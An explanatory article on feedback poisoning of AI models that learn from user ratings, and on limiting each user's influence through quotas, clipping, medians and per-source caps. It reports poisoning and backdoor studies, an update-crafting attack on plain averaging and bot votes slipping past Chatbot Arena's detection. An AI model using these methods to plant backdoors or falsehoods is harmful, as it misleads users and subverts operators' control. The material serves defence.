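# Limiting each user's influence on a model that learns from feedback

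## How a model learns from its users, and where a limit can be placed

Many companies keep updating their AI models after release, using records of what people click, rate, accept or correct. Some updates happen every few months and others within the hour. A model that its operator updates in this way, continuously or in frequent batches, is an online learner. Its weakness is that anyone who supplies data has some influence over the model. Feedback poisoning occurs when people give ratings, messages or corrections in order to change the model in a way its operator does not want, as users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016.

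Operators can try to recognise hostile feedback and discard it. They can also cap the effect that any one source has on the model, whether or not that source is hostile. The main advantage of caps is that operators do not have to judge anyone's motives, but they must decide what counts as one source, which may be an account, a device, a person or an organisation.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

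Suppose someone using a chat assistant gives an answer a thumbs-up. The app records the conversation, the answer, the rating and the account that gave it. Many products collect feedback without a rating button. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to open-source training software, describes a code-editor plug-in that reports a suggestion as accepted when the programmer presses the Tab key. The plug-in reports a rejection if ten seconds pass without that keypress or the programmer makes some other edit.

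The operator then selects records for training, which changes how much weight each one carries. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used "Love" reactions, hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers assembled a million training examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, giving hearts far more weight in training than their share of ordinary traffic. They did no major filtering and left adversarial examples in, relying on a separate safety score later in training to limit the damage.

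The operator must next turn the record into a training signal. Some operators convert feedback directly, without an intermediate model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the scheme behind Tab, the software company Cursor's code-completion model. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. Training then makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies two methods for chat models that also use feedback directly. KTO uses single likes and dislikes to raise or lower the probability of the rated answer, while DPO uses pairs of answers to make the preferred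 answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Other operators first train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Han and colleagues adapted a language model with 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart. A model with 70 billion parameters then wrote four candidate answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training used the answer selected by score. For other sets of prompts, the selection used scores for helpfulness and safety. A rating therefore affects answers to questions that the rater never asked. The operator has to apply any limit on each user's influence while training the reward model, because the scores that the larger model later learns from can't be traced to individual raters.

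With either method, software computes parameter changes from different sources' data, combines them, and produces a new version of the model. Operators usually test that version before releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists automated evaluations, hands-on checks by experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. These tests examine the finished model as a whole, so they may well miss a change confined to a few topics.

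### How often products learn from their users

Recommender systems have the shortest cycles, and some update within an hour of the feedback. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender in a live experiment at Yandex Music that kept receiving updates based on recent interactions while it served listeners. In the system that *CS3* (2026) covers, the model often changes about 30 minutes after an item is displayed, including the wait for the user's reaction. *TAGR* (2026) reports continual training on the interaction logs of Kuaishou's live-stream advertising system, which serves more than 400 million people a day. xAI's README for *Phoenix*, the recommendation system behind the feed on X, describes the production model as training continuously on real-time data.

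Coding tools can update their models from user feedback within hours. Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a cycle of about five hours for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, including a run through test suites. Tab needs a short cycle because its training method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own behaviour, and once the parameters change, the old records describe a different model.

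Batched retraining is a slower and more familiar method, in which the operator gathers feedback for a while, trains on it, and replaces the model. The interval can be a day, as with the video-streaming ranker in *TubiFM* (2026), but it has been longer for general chat assistants. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after May 2024, and by the last one it was using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one reward signal among several. A longer interval gives people more time to inspect the data and the retrained model, and it also means an attacker must wait longer to find out whether an attempt to influence the model has worked.

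In classic federated learning, many devices compute updates on their own data and a server combines them, so the raw data never leave the device. Each cycle of collecting updates, combining them and changing the model is called a round. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the standard example. Xu and Zhang (2025) state in *Synthetic and federated* that all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data use federated learning with a formal privacy guarantee. The older version of the system trained a Japanese model in 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round.

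*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google has since changed the design. Phones now upload encrypted training data, and servers with protected hardware compute the updates, running only programs that Google has published in advance. Training an English model took three weeks, compared with two months for its predecessor. The change stretches the usual definition of federated learning. It also means that the owner of a tampered phone, who could previously send any update, can now only send false data, from which Google's program computes the update.

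### Gradients, updates and averages

A reward model with two parameters is enough to show the arithmetic. For each answer, it takes two numbers between 0 and 2, one for how detailed the answer is and one for how much it agrees with the user. The model multiplies each number by a separate parameter, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability of a thumbs-up. Both parameters start at zero, so every answer initially gets a probability of 0.5.

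The gradient lists how fast the prediction error grows as each parameter rises. For the usual measure of error on yes-or-no predictions, it equals the predicted probability minus the actual outcome (1 for a thumbs-up, 0 for a thumbs-down), multiplied by each of the answer's two numbers, detail and agreement. Suppose the model predicts a 0.5 probability that Ana will give a thumbs-up to an answer with detail 1.2 and agreement 1.6, and she does. The gradient is (0.5 − 1) × (1.2, 1.6) = (−0.6, −0.8). Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so with a step of 1, Ana's rating would change them by (0.6, 0.8).

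An update is a vector, an arrow with a direction and a length. The direction sets whether each parameter rises or falls, and by how much relative to the others. The length sets the overall size of the change. Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of Ana's update as √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. The same formula, with more terms under the root, works for a model with billions of parameters.

Ben gives a thumbs-down to an answer with detail 0.4 and agreement 1.6, which calls for (−0.2, −0.8). Cleo likes an answer with detail 1.6 and agreement 0, which calls for (0.8, 0). The average of the three updates is (0.4, 0). To finish the round, the operator applies

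new parameters = old parameters + server step × average update.

With a server step of 1, the parameters go from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0). The model now predicts that people like detail, while Ana's and Ben's ratings have cancelled out on agreement. Federated systems use the same formula, but each device usually trains for a while on its own data and then sends the resulting change in the parameters.

### Why a plain average gives no protection

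Now suppose Cleo controls her device and can send any vector. She wants the average to be (0, 10), which would make the model predict a thumbs-up for almost any answer that agrees with the user. Because there are three sources, she multiplies her target by three, then subtracts the sum of the other two vectors to get 3 × (0, 10) − (0.4, 0) = (−0.4, 30). The average of (0.6, 0.8), (−0.2, −0.8) and (−0.4, 30) is exactly (0, 10).

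Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this works in general. Let the server combine n vectors V₁, …, Vₙ by any weighted sum with weights λ₁, …, λₙ, none of them zero, and let U be the result the attacker wants. The attacker, in position n, sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ,

and the sum equals U. Giving sources unequal weights therefore does not help, unless the operator already knows whose weight to set to zero. Nor do large numbers help. Among 10,000 equally weighted sources the attacker has to send a vector roughly 10,000 times as long as the target, but a longer vector only means larger numbers in a message. The proof assumes that the attacker knows everyone else's updates, though ignorance costs little in practice: had Cleo simply sent (0, 30), the average would have been about (0.13, 10).

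Most people who rate a chatbot cannot send vectors. Hillel and colleagues stress that these users choose a prompt and a rating, while the model writes the answer and the operator's software computes the gradient. A single rating therefore has a limited effect in the toy model, because the two input numbers cannot exceed 2. Users can instead gain influence by submitting many ratings. If the operator averages over ratings instead of over sources, someone who files 500 ratings has 500 times the weight of someone who files one.

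Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) raise a serious objection to these concerns in *Back to the Drawing Board*. They argue that researchers had assumed unrealistically strong attackers, such as one controlling a quarter of all Gboard installations, some 250 million phones. They tested the plain average against attackers with smaller shares. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, the model normally reached 83.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 81.4% when 0.1% of the devices trained on fabricated data, and to 73.4% when 0.01% sent manipulated updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues call the plain average highly robust based on such results.

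The experiments do not contradict the proof, which assumes an attacker who is present in the round and can send anything. They also show how much it helps when attackers are rare. If 0.01% of phones are hostile, a round of 6,500 phones includes fewer than one of them on average. Still, whoever runs the service would find it hard to call a model robust if it loses ten percentage points of accuracy when one device in ten thousand is hostile. The attacks in these tests also aimed to lower overall accuracy. An attacker who wants to plant one false claim could succeed without changing that figure much.

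### Five places for a limit

An invented service, called the example service, helps show where limits can act. Once a day, its operator collects one model update from each of 10,000 sources. The operator shortens any update longer than 1 to length 1, averages all the updates and adds the average to the model's parameters with a server step of 1. An attacker controls ten of the sources, or 0.1%.

An operator can first limit a user's influence when records enter the training set. A quota caps how many items the operator accepts from one source in a given period, which limits the influence of a person who files 500 ratings. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping the amount of data per device was highly effective against fabricated data. The cap doesn't constrain a device that computes its own update, because that device can ignore its data altogether.

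At the next stage, the example service shortens update vectors that are too long, which is called clipping. Clipping would have reduced Cleo's update from (−0.4, 30) to roughly (−0.01, 1). The operator, or software the operator trusts, must be able to clip each update separately. A server can't do this if it can't see the individual updates, and the older Gboard system used cryptography to limit what its server could learn about each phone's update.

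The next step is to combine the updates. Here an operator can replace the average with a rule that bounds the effect of a minority of extreme vectors. The median is a simple example. For the second parameter in the toy example, the three sources sent 0.8, −0.8 and 30, so the median is Ana's 0.8. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, deployed federated applications still used only the average in 2021.

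Each of these measures applies only within a single round. An attacker who stays within every limit can still push in the same direction round after round, so an operator may also want to cap a source's total contribution over weeks or months. Gboard has had a limit of this kind to protect privacy. Under the old system, a phone could contribute to the English model once every six days, which came to at most eight contributions over 5,000 rounds. Daly and colleagues report that the new system lowers the maximum to three.

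The remaining place for a limit is the identity behind the account. Quotas, clipping and caps over time all apply per source, so someone who opens a thousand accounts receives a thousand allowances. The attacker's ten sources at the example service might be ten people acting together or one person with ten email addresses, and the service cannot tell which from the updates alone.

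## What attackers have achieved through user feedback

Publicly documented attacks on products that learn from their users are rare, and companies have disclosed little about them. Most measurements of feedback poisoning come from experiments in which researchers plant hostile data in the training sets of fairly small models. In several of these experiments, a few hundred hostile items changed how a model behaved on a narrow topic or in response to a particular phrase. Other attempts failed. Success usually depended on what the attacker controlled and how the operator trained the model.

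### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated how a 19-year-old American might write. The company intended Tay to learn more as more people chatted with it (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016). Some users sent it racist and sexist messages, and it began posting similar tweets. Microsoft suspended the account after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised on 25 March. He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

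Lee did not explain how the attack worked, as PCWorld pointed out at the time. Tay would repeat a phrase if a user told it to, and according to Zeus News, many of its worst tweets were copies of what users had written. Many observers believed that Tay also learned these phrases and reused them. Microsoft never disclosed whether it did, or whether the repeating was built in or learned.

Tay wrote other offensive tweets without being asked to. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler. Tay may have learned to give such answers from earlier conversations with users or from the data that Microsoft used before the launch. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* describes those data as anonymised public material and text by professional comedians.

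It is therefore unclear what a cap on each user's influence would have changed. A limit on training could not have prevented the tweets in which Tay repeated a phrase on command, because repeating a phrase requires no learning. If Tay was learning from its conversations, a cap might have slowed the damage, but how much would have depended on the number of accounts that took part, which Microsoft did not give.

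### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

Gmail is a clearer case, because the attackers targeted the training data. Users can tell Gmail that a message in the spam folder is legitimate, and the filter learns from these reports. According to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018.

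Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, does not say whether any of the attempts shifted the filter. He advises operators to prevent a small group of users from supplying a large fraction of the training data. Operators can cap the number of examples each user contributes, or give less weight to users who report a lot. He also recommends comparing each new model with its predecessor before release.

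In earlier experiments, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages for SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, could make the filter useless. They also designed narrower attacks that stopped a victim from receiving particular emails.

A cap on each account's influence does less against many people acting together. Bursztein describes how a group of users from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the CNN app's ranking in Apple's and Google's app stores. Even if the stores had accepted only one rating per person, a large enough group could have done the same.

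### Changing a chat model with ratings alone

Hillel and colleagues ran the experiments closest to an attack on a modern chat product. Their attacker has an ordinary account and controls only prompts and ratings. The attacker writes prompts that sometimes lead the model to make a false statement, and gives a thumbs-up when it does. The researchers tested whether the model would later repeat the falsehood to people who asked a normal question.

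The researchers mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on a second model of similar size. The standard training set had 2,000 items, 200 of them hostile and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preference data. The researchers created the hostile items themselves to simulate a user's logs. They trained the models with KTO, which learns from single likes and dislikes.

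One attack promoted the claim that an invented animal, the "wag", lives in the African jungle. Researchers then asked the model to choose between a false statement about the animal and a correct one. The original model chose the false statement 5% of the time, and the attacked model chose it 51% of the time. This rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts had also included the question whose answer the attacker wanted to influence. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed.

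Each question had two options, so a model choosing at random would score 50%. The 51% result therefore shows that the model had lost its preference for the truth, and only the 65% result shows that it preferred the falsehood. The results for false financial news are stronger. The original model chose the false headline 34% of the time, but after training on 100 hostile items mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so 73% of the time.

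The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training items, as many as 40% of them hostile, the model still gave its original answers to open-ended questions about the animals and the financial news. False claims appeared in 16% of answers only after the researchers raised the dataset to 10,000 items and made half of them hostile. A commercial service would probably notice that much hostile feedback about one claim.

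Insecure code was an exception. With the standard 200 hostile items, 60% of the model's answers to open-ended coding requests left out a check that confirms a server's identity. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does occasionally than to teach it a new fact that contradicts its training. If they are right, operators should worry most about faults the model already shows, such as careless coding or flattery.

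Switching the training method from KTO to DPO weakened the attack considerably. Hillel and colleagues report effects of 11% in the two-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers, which they call comparable to KTO, although the numbers are far lower. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar gap in a DPO experiment with 10% poisoned pairs. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts. A possible reason is that DPO rewards a model for widening the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer, which it can do without becoming very likely to write the preferred one.

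Attackers have much more influence when they control the text. In a separate test, Hillel and colleagues put the false answers directly into 10% of the training data, as an attacker with inside access could. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of two-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. A product that trains on user-written corrections may be closer to this case than to the one where users only rate responses.

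None of these tests capped the number of items per user. Hillel and colleagues present the attack as something a single person could do, but that person would need to get hundreds of ratings into the training set. A cap would force the attacker to recruit helpers or open more accounts. The tests also do not show how larger models would respond. The researchers prompted GPT-5 to produce the false statements, and it did so in 43% of trials, but they did not train it on the resulting feedback.

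### When the number of hostile items matters more than their share

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of hostile feedback items mattered more than their share of the total. A larger user base may therefore protect a model less than operators might expect, even though it reduces each attacker's share of the feedback. The researchers suspect that because ordinary feedback concerns other subjects, it does little to cancel a consistent push towards one claim.

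Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on certain inputs while ordinary performance stays normal. In their main experiment, a trigger phrase made the model write gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text.

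A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general language model into an assistant. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

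The attacker wrote the documents and model answers used in these experiments. A thumbs-up carries far less information, so 250 is not a reliable estimate of how many ratings an attacker would need. Backdoors also have an advantage over false claims about familiar subjects, because ordinary data almost never contain the trigger and so don't contradict the planted behaviour. Honest users who ask about a real company, however, may well give a false answer a thumbs-down.

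Training in batches probably explains part of the result. In the fine-tuning experiments, the software updated the model after each batch of 32 examples. A poisoned example makes up 1/32 of its batch whether the dataset contains 1,000 examples or 100,000, because extra clean data add more batches without making each batch larger.

At the example service, by contrast, each source has a weight of 1/10,000 in the model's single daily update. If the number of honest sources doubled and the server step stayed at 1, each attacker's weight would fall by about half. An operator who feeds user ratings into training in small batches would lose most of this dilution and have more reason to limit how many records each source can supply.

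The timing of an attack can also matter. Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples in total when they packed many into the same batch. They suspect that a model must train on poisoned data in a certain number of separate steps before it learns the behaviour. If so, an attacker who contributes a little in each round could need fewer examples than one who sends them all at once.

Later training can weaken the effect. Souly and colleagues continued training some backdoored models on clean data and found that the backdoor faded at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a related result for models that had learned to favour one named entity over another from text planted in public online discussions. Fine-tuning on clean instructions left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million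 parameters, but less than 15% in models roughly ten to twenty times that size. Because an online learner keeps receiving honest feedback, attackers may have to keep contributing to preserve their influence. Limits on user feedback would not apply to the planted text, however, because it reaches the model through web data.

### Poisoned preference data

Many chat models learn from preference data, in which people compare two answers and pick the better one. Researchers have mostly studied attackers who work as paid annotators or supply a dataset. These attackers have more control than a typical user because they can alter the comparisons directly. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that such an attacker could make a model write longer answers by reversing selected comparisons. Longer answers use more of the operator's computing power, but the model's performance on safety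 did not suffer, so the operator might mistake the change for a difference in style.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, found that an attacker can corrupt a model by poisoning very few comparisons, if they are chosen well. In a dataset of 42,537 pairs of answers to potentially harmful requests, they added a trigger to 0.5% of the prompts, about 212, and reversed the preferences. Models trained on this data with DPO gave harmful answers when the trigger appeared. In earlier work on PPO, a method that trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model, researchers had needed to poison at least 3% to 4% of the data.

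The attacker in this experiment had a lot of inside knowledge. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a model on the clean data, then used it to find the pairs that would influence training most. After they trained Llama 2 7B for five passes over data attacked this way, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its answers at an average of 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. When they picked the same number of pairs at random, the average was 2.3, no higher than with a fifth as many pairs. The most influential pairs also differed from model to model, so an outsider would struggle to find them by experimenting on a substitute model.

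Attacks without a trigger were far less efficient. Even when Pathmanathan and colleagues carefully selected which data to poison, they had to poison 25% of it to get the effect that random poisoning achieved with 50%. That is reassuring for operators who mainly fear a general decline in behaviour. Filtering out hostile data may not work, though, because the anomaly-detection methods that the researchers tried missed the poisoned pairs. The attack was also stronger when the operator made more passes over the data or set a weaker penalty for departing from the original model.

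Some attacks damage the reward model without having much effect on the chat model. *SAFER* (2025) describes an attack that reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the preference labels, selecting them with a tool that examines a reward model's internal features. The reward model became much worse at judging safety, but not at judging ordinary chat. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues found that reversing 5% of the comparisons used to train a reward model had almost no effect on the chat model that PPO then trained.

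Sanderson and colleagues then combined this attack with an earlier one. A model usually learns from examples of good answers before it learns from preferences, and the researchers planted a backdoor through those examples. Clean preference training afterwards seemed to remove the backdoor. But when they poisoned both the examples and the reward model's data, the backdoor worked in the larger models they tested, although neither attack had succeeded alone.

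With DPO, the two attacks strengthened each other. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs made a 1.7-billion-parameter model give harmful answers to 92.8% of triggered prompts. Poisoning 1% of the pairs and about 22 of the 4,500 earlier refusal examples raised this to 100%. Operators who test limits on feedback should therefore start from the model they will deploy, because a test that starts from a clean model can't show whether a small amount of hostile feedback would revive something planted earlier.

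### Describing the attacker before choosing a limit

The published results vary too much for an operator to base a defence on any single number. A limit that stops one person with a single account may be useless against a patient group, so the operator needs to describe the expected attacker first. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring an attack by, among other things, its success rate, the amount of data it needs, how long its effects last and how well it avoids detection. For an online learner, an operator can reduce most of this to the attacker's goal, access, number of sources and patience.

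The attacker's goal should be specific enough to test. "Spread misinformation" is too vague, because Hillel and colleagues got very different results when the model chose between two statements than when it wrote its own answer. The entry should name the behaviour, the questions on which it would appear, and how often it must appear for the operator to count the attack as successful. It should also state whether the attacker wants a backdoor, since ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger.

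An attacker's access includes both what they can change and what they can see. A user who writes corrections has more control than one who only rates answers, and someone who can send a complete model update has more control than either. Knowledge of the training data also helps the attacker, as the experiments with selected preference pairs showed. If the operator is unsure how much access an attacker has, it is safer to overestimate it.

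The number of sources should appear as a count as well as a percentage, because the percentage alone can make a threat look negligible. Patience is how many rounds the attacker will keep contributing. It also matters whether the attacker can query each new version of the model, because they can then see which attempts are working.

The table applies the template to the example service. The attack's goal and length are illustrative, and another operator would replace them.

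| Entry | What to write down | Attacker of the example service |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The unwanted behaviour, where it should appear and how often it counts as success | A false claim about one company in at least 20% of open-ended answers about that company |
| Access | What the attacker can change, and what the attacker knows or can see | Can send any update from each source under its control; knows the training method but not other sources' updates |
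| Number of sources | A count, a share of all sources and the likely cost of adding more | 10 of 10,000, or 0.1%; the operator still has to estimate the cost of an eleventh |
| Patience | The number of rounds, and whether the attacker can test each new version | 365 daily rounds, with a chance to question the model after each one |

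## Deciding what counts as one source and setting its quota

A quota is the easiest limit to build, because the operator only has to count records before training starts. The operator must decide whose records to count together and how many of them to accept. Both decisions require guesses about attackers, and both exclude some honest feedback.

### What to count as one source

The unit that counts as one source should be hard to get more of, because an attacker who has used up one source's quota will look for another. Few honest people should share a unit, because everyone who shares it also shares its quota. None of the usual units meets both requirements well.

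| Unit | How an attacker gets another | What the operator must record | Honest feedback lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Sends another message | Nothing about the user | Almost none |
| Session | Clears the browser's cookies | A temporary identifier | Some from people who work in long sessions |
| Account | Signs up again | Which account gave which feedback | All from people who refuse to sign up |
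| Device | Buys or simulates another device | A lasting identifier, which can reveal that two accounts belong to one person | Some from families, schools and libraries that share devices |
| Payment method | Gets another card | A link between feedback and a financial identity | All from people who use a free version |
| Organisation | Registers another organisation | Where the user works or studies | Most from large employers, if a thousand staff count as one source |

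Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. It ranks models rather than training them, but it also has to limit each visitor's influence. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, by Zhao, Rush and Goyal, reports that in late 2024 the site used IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, both to tell users apart and to cap daily votes. An IP address is a weak way to define one source, because everyone in an office may share one and an attacker can switch between many. The site also used two commercial services to detect bots. In October 2024 the researchers had a program submit 100 queries and vote on the answers, and it got past both services. The program voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking.

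Requiring a login makes it harder for one person to count as several sources, but it also changes who gives feedback. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) recommends logins tied to an email address, a social media profile or a phone number, and warns that people may use a site differently when they are not anonymous. A chat assistant could first lose ratings on medical or legal questions, where the operator may need them most.

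The operator can reduce the privacy risk by storing a scrambled code in place of each user's name. The code has to stay the same for the whole quota period so that the software can count that user's ratings. With a daily quota, the code can change every day, so the stored records reveal less about each person than they would with a yearly quota.

Units can also be nested. An operator might accept five items a day from each account and 200 from each organisation, so that a company can't steer the model by telling all its staff to rate answers a certain way. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to privacy methods, notes that the techniques for limiting individual users also work for larger units such as organisations.

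Some records, such as a document that three colleagues edited, belong to several people. Accepting that document counts against all three colleagues' quotas, so the software can't choose each person's records separately. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) presents an algorithm that treats each record as a link between its owners and tries to keep as many records as possible without letting anyone exceed the quota.

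### Limiting feedback when it arrives and when training starts

A rate limit restricts how many actions a source can take in a given time, such as 50 ratings an hour. It works best when an attacker has to make many attempts for each useful one. On Chatbot Arena, someone promoting a model must keep asking questions until that model appears. In simulations from *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, lifting the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes but about 206,000 questions. A limit on questions would therefore hinder this attacker far more than the same limit on votes.

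In the feedback-poisoning attack by Hillel and colleagues, the prompt makes the model choose at random between a true and a false statement. The attacker gives a thumbs-up to the false one and a thumbs-down to the true one, so either answer produces poisoned feedback and few attempts are wasted. A rate limit high enough to allow ordinary conversation would hardly slow this attack.

A quota applied at training is usually more useful. The product accepts every rating, and the operator later selects at most q items from each source. Users don't notice the limit, and attackers can't easily tell which items counted. The operator can also lower q and retrain after discovering an attack.

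The software should select the items at random after the period has ended. If it always took the first five, an attacker could send five hostile items each morning and then behave normally. With random selection, an attacker who hides five hostile items among 45 ordinary ones would get an average of only 0.5 hostile items into training. Someone who sends only hostile items would still get five into training, but this is easier to spot.

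Removing near-duplicates stops people from submitting the same item repeatedly. Chatbot Arena removes repeats of the most common 0.1% of prompts. For feedback, the operator could compare wording and keep one item from each group of close matches. This works well against careless attackers. It would probably do little against the attack by Hillel and colleagues, because mixing several phrasings of their prompt worked as well as using one in two-choice tests and slightly better in open-ended tests. Filtering duplicates across sources also removes honest feedback, since many people ask the same popular questions.

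Suspending repetitive users has a similar problem. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested a rule that discards a user's next 200 votes after a run of identical ones. The rule caught attackers who always abstained or declared a tie when their favoured model was absent, but attackers who voted at random in those cases could avoid it.

Another method keeps every item but reduces its weight. In a plain average, a source that supplies n of the N items has a share of n/N. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) starts from this kind of average, with some users supplying many more items than others. If the operator instead gives each of a source's n items a weight of 1/n, every source has a total weight of 1.

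Weighting each item by 1/n makes a single careless click count as much as a specialist's 500 considered ratings. It also lets an attacker with many accounts get the full weight of each account with one rating. A compromise is to give each item a weight of 1 if its source has q items or fewer, and q/n if it has more. With q = 5, three ratings count in full, while 500 ratings count for 0.01 each. A source's total weight never exceeds five, as with a quota, but the model can learn from all of a heavy user's feedback.

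All these methods assume that the operator can count the items. In classic federated learning, the server cannot count the examples that went into an update, so the program on the device has to apply the quota. The dataset cap that Shejwalkar and colleagues found effective works this way.

### How Gboard limits each phone

To protect privacy, Gboard limits how often a phone can contribute to training, which also reduces how often one phone can push the model in a chosen direction. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) lists this limit as one of three things that determine the strength of the privacy guarantee, along with the amount of random noise and the number of rounds. By February 2023, models trained this way served ten languages and regional variants.

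In the older system, a phone that had contributed could not contribute again until a timer ran out, which took 48 to 144 hours depending on the model (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*). Google had earlier used a 24-hour timer for a model for the Spanish used in Spain, which kept a phone's contributions at least 313 rounds apart. With a 144-hour timer, the minimum gap grew to 526 rounds, and no phone could contribute more than three times in 1,900 rounds.

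The number of phones limits how long the gap can be. Google estimated that about 4.2 million phones could contribute to the Spanish model, and each round used at least 6,500 of them. Every phone would have contributed after about 647 rounds, so a longer gap would leave too few phones for the next round. Smaller groups of users get weaker limits. Portuguese in Portugal had about 830,000 phones and a 48-hour timer. Its gap was only 54 rounds, and one phone could contribute up to eight times in 530 rounds.

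Even with a timer, some phones can take part more often than others. A phone could contribute only while it was charging and connected to Wi-Fi, and Daly and colleagues report that the system favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular times. During training of the Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. An attacker could have gained influence by leaving phones plugged in all day.

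The new system collects the data before it plans the rounds, so it can use every upload equally often, with the longest possible gap between uses. For an English model, Google collected 11.8 million uploads. At 6,500 uploads per round, the software can run about 1,800 rounds before reusing any, which is why the maximum is lower, at three contributions per phone. The old system's gap for the same model was only 561 rounds.

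Both systems count each device as one source. Xu and colleagues note that a device corresponds to one user only if that person has a single device. They also limit their privacy guarantee to "well-behaved clients". Someone who modified a phone could presumably bypass its timer, whereas the new system runs its schedule on servers that the phone's owner doesn't control.

### How many accounts an attack needs

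Suppose an attack needs m hostile items in the training data. The operator accepts at most q items per account in each training window, such as a day, and every training run uses the data from the last W windows. One account can then have qW items in the data at once, so the attacker needs

accounts = m / (qW), rounded up.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* uses the same kind of calculation for votes, then multiplies the result by the price of an account to estimate the cost of an attack.

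In the two-choice tests by Hillel and colleagues, 100 hostile items had a clear effect (m = 100). If the quota is five items per window and the operator keeps only the current window's data, an attacker needs 20 accounts to submit that many. If the operator keeps ten windows of data, two accounts are enough, but the attack takes ten windows.

The attacker in the example service has ten sources and needs to supply 100 items of feedback. If the operator sets a daily quota of five items per source and trains on one day of feedback at a time, the attacker can supply only 50. If the operator trains on two days of feedback at a time, the same ten sources can supply all 100. An engineer might make that change to improve the model without realising that it doubles how much feedback every attacker can supply to each training run.

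Applying the quota to the whole training set fixes this. If each account can have at most five items in the data at any one time, W drops out of the formula and the attacker needs 20 accounts however long the operator keeps old feedback. The operator then has to keep track of accounts for longer, which somewhat reduces privacy.

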